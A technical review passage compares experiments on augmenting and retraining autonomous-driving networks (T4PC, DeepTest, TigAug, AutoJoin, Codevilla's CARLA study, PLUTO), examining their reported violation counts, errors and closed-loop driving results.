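The controlled study by Toledo and colleagues used no property-based augmentation. Its 400,487 frames came from six towns, each used once as the test town. The network received a single image as input, without the speed. Both versions of the network trained on the same frames and were intended to differ only in masking and the property loss. The table gives the number of violations across the six test towns.

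| Rule | Ordinary training | T4PC with this rule alone | T4PC with all six rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 522 | 192 | 423 |
| Red light | 4,198 | 854 | 1,118 |
| Clear road | 2,293 | 1,511 | 1,781 |
| Green light | 588 | 190 | 471 |
| Right edge | 5,912 | 0 | 0 |
| Left edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence that masking and the property loss can reduce violations without any copies. But the rules interfere with one another, and when the network trained on all six, violations of the vehicle-ahead rule fell by only 19 per cent, compared with 63 per cent when it trained on that rule alone. Toledo and colleagues emphasise that no rule did worse overall, but some did worse in particular towns. In Town 07, training on all six rules raised vehicle-ahead violations from 133 to 227.

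T4PC usually made imitation only slightly less accurate, with errors against the recorded labels rising by an average of 0.27 per cent across the study. Fine-tuning a network that had already finished training sometimes increased errors more. For the green-light rule, the acceleration error rose by 15 per cent. T4PC also needed more computing time, about 612 milliseconds per batch instead of 232. Fifteen passes took 206 minutes instead of 78, plus about 100 minutes for loading the data in either case.

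These tests are open-loop and count the same rule violations that the property loss penalises. The Interfuser experiment is closer to real use because the system drove in CARLA. Its training data contained no property-based copies. Training signals cannot pass through Interfuser's hand-written controller, which is more than 400 lines long, so the team trained a small network to imitate the controller's acceleration. They used this network, which had an average error of 0.04, during fine-tuning.

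| Training length | Version | Red-light infractions | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Route timeouts | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Without T4PC | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 59.44 ± 8.33 |
| 10% | With T4PC | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 58.40 ± 9.22 |
| 15% | Without T4PC | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 59.45 ± 8.35 |
| 15% | With T4PC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 63.90 ± 8.33 |
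| 20% | Without T4PC | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 60.15 ± 6.92 |
| 20% | With T4PC | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 62.48 ± 9.16 |

At 20 per cent, red-light infractions fell from 0.42 to 0.19 and pedestrian collisions from 0.28 to 0.17, but timeouts rose from 0.14 to 0.23. All three changes were significant, while the differences in driving score were not. Collisions with vehicles were higher with T4PC at every length, although one of the four rules is to brake for a vehicle ahead. Those increases were not significant either. Toledo and colleagues suggest that the timeouts may come from the imitation controller's errors or from the clear-road rule, which does not help the car at junctions where lanes overlap.

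Together, the two studies make it plausible that the property loss also accounted for much of TCP's improvement. They aren't conclusive, because the red-light rule applied to about 35 per cent of Interfuser's frames, while the rule for moving cars at stop signs applied to only 0.44 per cent of TCP's original frames. A larger penalty weight could make up for the small number of frames, but it could not add new speeds to the training data, and it is unclear whether TCP needed them.

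### What an infraction count leaves out

Stop signs remain difficult for newer models. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a model that learned by driving among copies of itself. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations and found that the model stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching the junction. They also examined 110 traffic-light violations and found that in about 84 per cent, the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line. They suspect that these cases reflect a difference between their training rules and CARLA's.

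T4PC has a similar mismatch between training and testing. Its rules apply to single moments within 10 metres of the sign, whereas a stop-sign test depends on a sequence of moments. In *CaRL*, for example, a car runs a stop sign if it crosses without first slowing to 0 m/s. A model could brake correctly in most frames and still roll across the line without stopping. The T4PC paper reports how many infractions remained but not how they happened. A model that misses the sign may need more varied images, while one that brakes too late may need more examples at higher speeds.

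The results also come only from simulation, with error-free scene graphs.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that separates the effects needs at least four versions of TCP:

| Training data | Ordinary loss | Masked loss and property loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames | Baseline | Penalty alone |
| Original frames and copies with new speeds | Copies alone | Full T4PC |

The "copies alone" version should contain only speed changes that leave the recorded label correct, because wrong labels would put it at a disadvantage. All versions should also receive the same number of training updates.

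Sudhakar and colleagues used a design of this kind for driving at traffic lights. They tested two changes to training, separately and together. One gave more weight to frames in which the driver brakes or pulls away, and the other made the network predict the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. In scenes with lights or stop lines, the average path error over three seconds was 0.274 metres without either change, 0.264 with the extra weight, 0.255 with the extra predictions and 0.247 with both. If the two improvements added up, the last figure would be 0.245, so the changes work well together but neither noticeably strengthens the other.

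They did not measure rule violations for the version with extra weight alone, so the effect of the extra weight by itself is unknown. With both changes, planned paths that overran the stop line at red fell from 7.3 to 6.8 per cent, while needless stops at green rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent. The tests were also open-loop, and the paper gives no measure of uncertainty. A TCP experiment should report stop-sign infractions, blocked cars and needless braking for every version.

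Two further versions would help to explain the result. One would apply the full T4PC loss to exact duplicates of the stop-sign frames. If it did as well as T4PC, the benefit came from repeating the frames rather than from changing the speeds. The other would label each copy with the action the rule requires and train with the ordinary loss. If the inference about masking is right, this version should perform about as well as T4PC, and a developer could handle stop signs without a property loss.

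The experiment should also vary δ, for example 1, 5, 10 and 25 per cent for moving cars and half as much for stopped ones. To test whether the model has learned a general response to speed, the team could remove all stop-sign examples between 2 and 5 m/s from training, then test the model at those speeds on frames with and without a stop sign and in closed-loop approaches.

The amount of training would be manageable. The baseline and the penalty-alone version don't depend on δ, so four values of δ give ten setups, or twelve with the two extra versions at δ = 10 per cent. Five models for each of the twelve setups make 60, the same number that Toledo and colleagues trained for TCP and Interfuser together. The test with missing speeds would require more models.

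## What other retraining experiments show

Other researchers have been retraining driving models on altered inputs since 2017, before Toledo and colleagues did. Most of them altered the image, for example by adding fog or blur or changing the brightness. Their results depend heavily on the test. A network trained on artificial fog usually does better in the same artificial fog, but it may still fail under a different disturbance or when it has to steer a moving car.

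### DeepTest's foggy and rainy frames

Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch, one of their three steering networks, with images generated by DeepTest. They made foggy and rainy versions of frames from one recorded drive and added a random 66 per cent of these to the original training data. They then tested the network on the remaining 34 per cent and on the unaltered versions of those frames.

| Test images | Mean squared error before | After | Change |
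|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 | −10% |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | −44% |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | −46% |

This test was easy because the fog and rain effects were the same as in training and the test frames came from the same drive. If the team drew the foggy frames independently, for about 88 per cent of the foggy test frames (1 − 0.34²) the training set contained a foggy version of the frame just before or just after. Many test frames would also have appeared in training in the other kind of weather. The network could therefore have lowered its error by memorising that stretch of road.

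After retraining, the error was lower on images with artificial rain (0.07) than on clear images (0.09). Rain hides parts of a road, so better handling of rain should at most make the two errors equal. The gap could come from memorised frames or from small differences between the test sets. Adding the clear frames from the same drive to a second network's training data would have shown how much the weather effects themselves contributed. In the digit experiment by Chen and colleagues, both networks at least trained on the same number of examples.

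Outside driving, the student project report *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru, 2024) claims an average robustness gain of 17 percentage points for image classifiers. However, its tables show an average gain of 9 points over the unmodified methods on the image set CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

### Traffic lights in altered photographs

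In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with networks that detect traffic lights. These networks draw a box around each light and label its state, such as "stop". The study tests only perception, because the networks don't control a car.

TigAug has twelve transformations in three groups.

| Group | Changes to the photograph | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain, snow, fog, lens flare | Stays the same |
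| Camera | Overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | Stays the same |
| Traffic light | Change the colour of lights, or move, add, rotate or shrink them | Changes with the image |

To change a traffic light's colour, TigAug cuts it out of the image, swaps red and green, turns the cut-out upside down so that red is still at the top, and pastes it back. The label changes from "stop" to "go" or the reverse.

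The team used two public datasets, LISA with 36,265 images and Bosch with 10,300, and put two-thirds of each into the training set. For each of twelve transformations, they altered all the training images and added a random 20 per cent of the altered images to the originals. Altered images therefore made up a sixth of the new training set, about the same share as in T4PC. The team retrained four detectors on each dataset for each transformation, producing 96 networks. They trained eight more with all twelve kinds of altered image at once, which made up about 70 per cent of the training data.

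The measure was mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds the lights, names their state correctly and places the boxes accurately. The original detectors scored on average 39.8 per cent lower on altered test images than on unaltered ones. On the altered images, the retrained detectors scored 67.5 per cent higher than the original ones. For the detector YOLOv5 on LISA, training on all twelve transformations raised the score on altered images from about 0.42 to 0.61, almost the 0.615 that the original detector reached on unaltered photographs. On LISA, the gain was 210.5 per cent for rotated lights and 193.5 per cent for fog, but only 6.4 per cent for shrunken lights.

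These gains were measured on transformations that were also in the training data. The scores after retraining are averages over the twelve transformations. Retraining changed results on unaltered photographs very little.

| Detector | LISA, before | LISA, after | Bosch, before | Bosch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.283 | 0.292 |
| YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.220 | 0.225 |
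| SSD | 0.315 | 0.326 | 0.057 | 0.065 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.443 | 0.155 | 0.153 |

The small losses are reassuring, but the detectors hardly gained anything either. Both datasets contain real variation in light and weather. Scoring the detectors separately on photographs taken in real rain or fog would show whether the artificial versions had prepared them for those conditions.

The study also tested how unrealistic images affect training. Graduate students spent two person-months inspecting the altered LISA images and judged an average of 27.9 per cent unnatural. The figure was below 10 per cent for five transformations and between 32 and 56 per cent for the other seven. Many of the unnatural snow and fog images hid the traffic light completely, so the relation "the detector should find the same lights" was false for them.

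Replacing the unnatural training images with natural ones made almost no difference to the scores on natural images. Lu and colleagues conclude that developers can use the transformed images without cleaning them by hand. The evidence supports this for these detectors, but even with the worst transformation, unnatural images made up less than a tenth of the training set. In T4PC's augmented data, about 97 per cent of the frames near a stop sign were altered copies, so there would be far fewer correct examples to offset a systematic error in their labels.

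### Steering networks and unfamiliar disturbances

A harder test trains a network on some disturbances and tests it on others. Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *AutoJoin*, did this with steering networks, including the one from DAVE-2. Their training method alters every image but keeps the recorded steering angle as the label. It makes one colour or brightness channel lighter or darker, adds noise or blur, or distorts the image as a curved lens would. For the colour channels the formula is

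v′ = αb + (1 − α)v,

where v is the old pixel value, b is the end of the scale and α is the strength. With b = 255 and α = 0.2, a value of 100 becomes 131. The label can be right only while the road remains visible, so the method caps the strength and never makes an image completely black. Training starts with unaltered images, and the maximum strength rises in steps as the network improves.

The team compared AutoJoin with five other methods:

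- AugMix layers several random alterations on top of one another.
- MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image and trains on the one that the network handles worst.
- AdvBN and AugMax use adversarial perturbations.
- A method that Shen and colleagues published in 2021 prepares sets of altered images at fixed strengths and, before each round of training, picks the set on which the network does worst.

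The next table gives mean accuracy in per cent, which measures how close the predicted steering angles are to the recorded ones. The first number in each cell is for the SullyChen dataset and the second is for A2D2, both recorded on real roads. AutoJoin and Shen's method trained models on the same kinds of disturbance as in the "single" column.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Single disturbances | Combined disturbances | Unseen disturbances |
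|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 86.2 / 78.0 | 66.2 / 61.5 | 38.5 / 43.1 | 67.4 / 59.4 |
| AdvBN | 79.5 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 67.6 | 44.9 / 43.8 | 68.0 / 70.6 |
| AugMix | 86.2 / 78.0 | 79.5 / 73.9 | 49.9 / 58.2 | 74.7 / 71.5 |
| AugMax | 85.3 / 77.2 | 81.2 / 75.1 | 51.5 / 60.8 | 76.5 / 72.7 |
| MaxUp | 79.2 / 78.9 | 77.4 / 78.4 | 61.7 / 71.6 | 73.5 / 76.8 |
| Shen's method | 87.4 / 80.5 | 84.7 / 78.8 | 53.7 / 67.4 | 78.5 / 75.3 |
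| AutoJoin | 89.5 / 84.7 | 86.9 / 83.7 | 64.7 / 79.1 | 81.9 / 80.3 |

Most of the benefit carried over to unseen disturbances. On SullyChen, Shen's method gained 18.5 points on the disturbances it had trained on and 11.1 on unseen ones, while AutoJoin gained 20.7 and 14.5. On A2D2, both methods kept more than 90 per cent of their gain on unseen disturbances. Comparing the two sets of disturbances is reasonably fair, because a network trained without altered images performed about equally well on both. These results are much better evidence than DeepTest's that a network can learn something more general than one fog effect.

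AutoJoin's lead may also come from a second training task. Besides steering, its network learns to reconstruct the clean image from the altered one, and Villarreal and colleagues credit part of the improvement to this task. AugMix, which is closer to plain augmentation, gained 7.4 and 12.1 points on unseen disturbances and lost nothing on unaltered images.

AdvBN and MaxUp, however, lost about 7 points on unaltered SullyChen images, so a car that mostly drives in good conditions might perform worse with them. The paper also claims that AutoJoin improves results on clean images by up to 300 per cent, which is easier to interpret in points. On SullyChen, AutoJoin gained 3.3 points over ordinary training, and Shen's method gained 1.2.

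Two other papers connect augmentation with adversarial training. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) generates foggy images designed to mislead a steering network and reports that training on them makes the network significantly more robust. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a complete driving model against adversarial noise and then tests it on six other disturbances: changed contrast, frost, snow, spatter and two kinds of random noise. Its path error was on average 0.15 lower than that of the comparison models, so training against adversarial noise also helped somewhat with other kinds of disturbance.

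### Better predictions and better driving

All of these tests were open-loop. To find out how well such results reflect driving ability, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks for their 2018 study. They measured each network at eleven stages of its training, recording its steering error on recorded drives and the share of trips it completed in the CARLA simulator. The networks controlled only the steering, while an automatic driver with full knowledge of the simulation controlled the throttle and brake.

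The correlations below are for an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather and exclude the half of the networks with the largest errors. A value of 1 would mean that the error predicts the success rate perfectly.

| Recordings used for the open-loop test | Measure of error | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward camera | Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with disturbances to the steering | Mean squared error | 0.54 |
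| Forward camera and two side cameras | Mean squared error | 0.77 |
| Forward camera | Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Forward camera | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the steering error accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in success (0.39²).

One reason is that ordinary recordings show the road only from where a good driver would be. The correlation improved when the recordings included views from the side or from a car that had been pushed off course, because a network needs to handle such views after its own mistakes. A foggy copy of an ordinary frame doesn't test this, since the car is still in the right place.

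Short mistakes also have little effect on average error, even when they are large. Suppose a network steers for five minutes at ten frames per second, or 3,000 frames, and is perfect except for five frames in a bend, when it is off by 30°. Its mean squared error is 5 × 900/3,000 = 1.5 square degrees. A network that is always off by about 1.2°, randomly to the left or right, has the same mean squared error but only makes the car weave slightly, whereas the 30° mistake may take it off the road.

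Codevilla and colleagues also found two of their own networks that had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip. The one that always crashed typically turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

DeepTest reports its retraining result as mean squared error on forward-camera images, the combination of metric and image type least closely related to driving performance. AutoJoin also reports absolute errors, which are somewhat more informative. On unseen disturbances of the SullyChen dataset, these errors fell from 10.94 with ordinary training to 5.12 with AutoJoin.

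The 2018 study also includes a closed-loop test of augmentation. The networks in the next table differ only in their use of image augmentation and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The augmentation was similar to that in the team's 2017 work, with changes such as brightness, blur and noise. Each network attempted 25 trips per town.

| Training | Error, training town | Trips completed | Error, new town | Trips completed |
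|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0014 | 23 | 0.0092 | 2 |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 21 | 0.0074 | 5 |
| High dropout | 0.0007 | 19 | 0.0166 | 1 |
| High dropout and augmentation | 0.0013 | 22 | 0.0051 | 9 |

In the new town, augmentation raised the number of completed trips from 1 to 9 out of 25. If the trips were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred times. The new town also had soft rain at sunset, which neither the training weather nor the image alterations included. The result is therefore direct evidence that changing images while keeping the label can improve driving in unfamiliar conditions. However, it comes from only one network per row, and the success rate was still poor.

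In the town used for training, the difference between 19 and 22 trips could easily be chance. Among the four networks, the larger a network's error there, the better it drove. A developer who chose by mean squared error would have rejected augmentation in the training town and accepted it in the new one.

The same study compared training with one camera and with three, two of which faced 30 degrees to the side. These side views resemble the shifted views used for DAVE-2. The extra cameras made little difference overall. With steering disturbances in the training data, the one-camera network completed 5 of 25 trips in the new town and the three-camera network completed 1.

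### Planners that read lists of objects

Some driving models plan from a map and a list of vehicles with their positions and speeds, and don't process images themselves. Their inputs are much easier to edit than images because a program can delete a car from a list without leaving a smudge or a missing shadow.

*Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) describes how one such planner, PLUTO, uses two kinds of edit. Positive edits still agree with the recorded driving, as deleting a parked car far behind the ego vehicle would. Negative edits deliberately contradict it, as placing a stationary car in the ego vehicle's path would. Training on such pairs, called contrastive learning, teaches the network to represent a scene much like its positive version and unlike its negative one. Nobody has to work out exactly how hard a car should brake for an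 inserted obstacle, because the network only has to learn that the old plan no longer fits.

PLUTO also addresses the shortcut that planners learn from past motion. Its input includes the car's current state but not its past states, because Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that planners given past states did very well in open-loop tests but worse in closed-loop ones.

Sonmez and colleagues did not test these edits separately. They added another form of augmentation, in which the planner learns from the other cars in a recording. The program picks a nearby car, recalculates the scene from that car's position, and uses the path that car drove as the label. Strictly, this isn't a metamorphic transformation, because the new label comes from the recording, not the old label. It avoids the false labels that a wrong output function would create, but the other driver may have driven badly.

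Most cars in the recordings drive straight ahead, so the program gives cars that turn a higher chance of being picked. It adds up the changes in each car's direction to get hᵢ, then picks car i with a probability proportional to exp(hᵢ/τ). At τ = 0.5, a car that turns through a right angle is about 23 times as likely to be picked as one that drives straight. At τ = 0.1 it is millions of times as likely, and when τ is infinite all cars are equally likely.

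The scores below are from closed-loop simulations based on nuPlan, a dataset of real drives. They run from 0 to 100 and combine collisions, safe distances, staying on the road, comfort and progress. The test scenarios came from 14 kinds of situation and were the ones in which an existing rule-based planner had done worst. Other traffic did not react to the planner being tested.

| Original training scenarios | No added cars | One car, τ = 0.5 | One car, τ = 0.1 | One car, all equally likely | Two cars, τ = 0.5 |
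|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 49.6 | 65.7 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| 100,000 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 75.4 | not reported |

The paper says that its method consistently outperforms the baseline, with gains of 7.13, 10.59 and 2.57 points. Each figure compares the baseline with the best setting in that row, chosen by its score on the same test. With 1,000 scenarios, two of the four settings did worse than no augmentation, one of them by 9 points. Adding a second car helped with 1,000 scenarios but lowered the score by more than 5 points with 10,000. The table gives one score per setting and doesn't show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated, so the smaller differences may mean little.

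Every reported setting beat the baseline with 10,000 and 100,000 scenarios, which is fairly good evidence that the extra examples improved the planner's driving. But each extra example showed a manoeuvre that a real driver had performed, whereas T4PC's copies repeat an existing scene with a new speed.

The results only partly apply to camera-based models. A planner that receives an exact list doesn't have to recognise a stop sign behind a tree, so its scores can't show whether augmentation improves recognition. They are more relevant to the decision that follows recognition. T4PC's change of speed is similar to editing a list, because it replaces one exact number and leaves the image unchanged. PLUTO also has a rule-based module that checks the proposed paths before one is chosen, so how the car drives depends only partly on the network.

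### From altered images to real roads

The experiments become fewer as the tests become more demanding.

| Kind of test | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same transformation as in training, open loop | Tian and colleagues, steering | Error 44% lower in fog and 46% lower in rain |
| Same transformation, perception only | Lu and colleagues, traffic lights | Score 67.5% higher on altered images, almost unchanged on real ones |
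| Unseen transformation, open loop | Villarreal and colleagues, steering | AutoJoin 14 to 21 points more accurate than ordinary training |
| Unfamiliar town and weather, closed loop in a simulator | Codevilla and colleagues, steering | 9 trips completed out of 25, against 1 |
| Recorded traffic, closed loop in a simulator | Sonmez and colleagues, planning from object lists | From 9 points worse to almost 11 points better |
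| Real road, with and without augmentation | None of these experiments | – |

None of these experiments isolates a change to the speed input or tests whether a car stops at a sign. The steering networks could not have shown whether a car stops, because they did not control the brakes.

The DAVE-2 network, trained partly on shifted and rotated images, has driven a real car. But a successful drive doesn't show what the altered images contributed. Measuring that would require testing two versions of the network, trained with and without them, on the same roads in comparable weather, with enough driving to distinguish any difference in mistakes from chance. Codevilla and colleagues consider large tests on real roads impractical for most researchers, so they used a simulator for their comparison.
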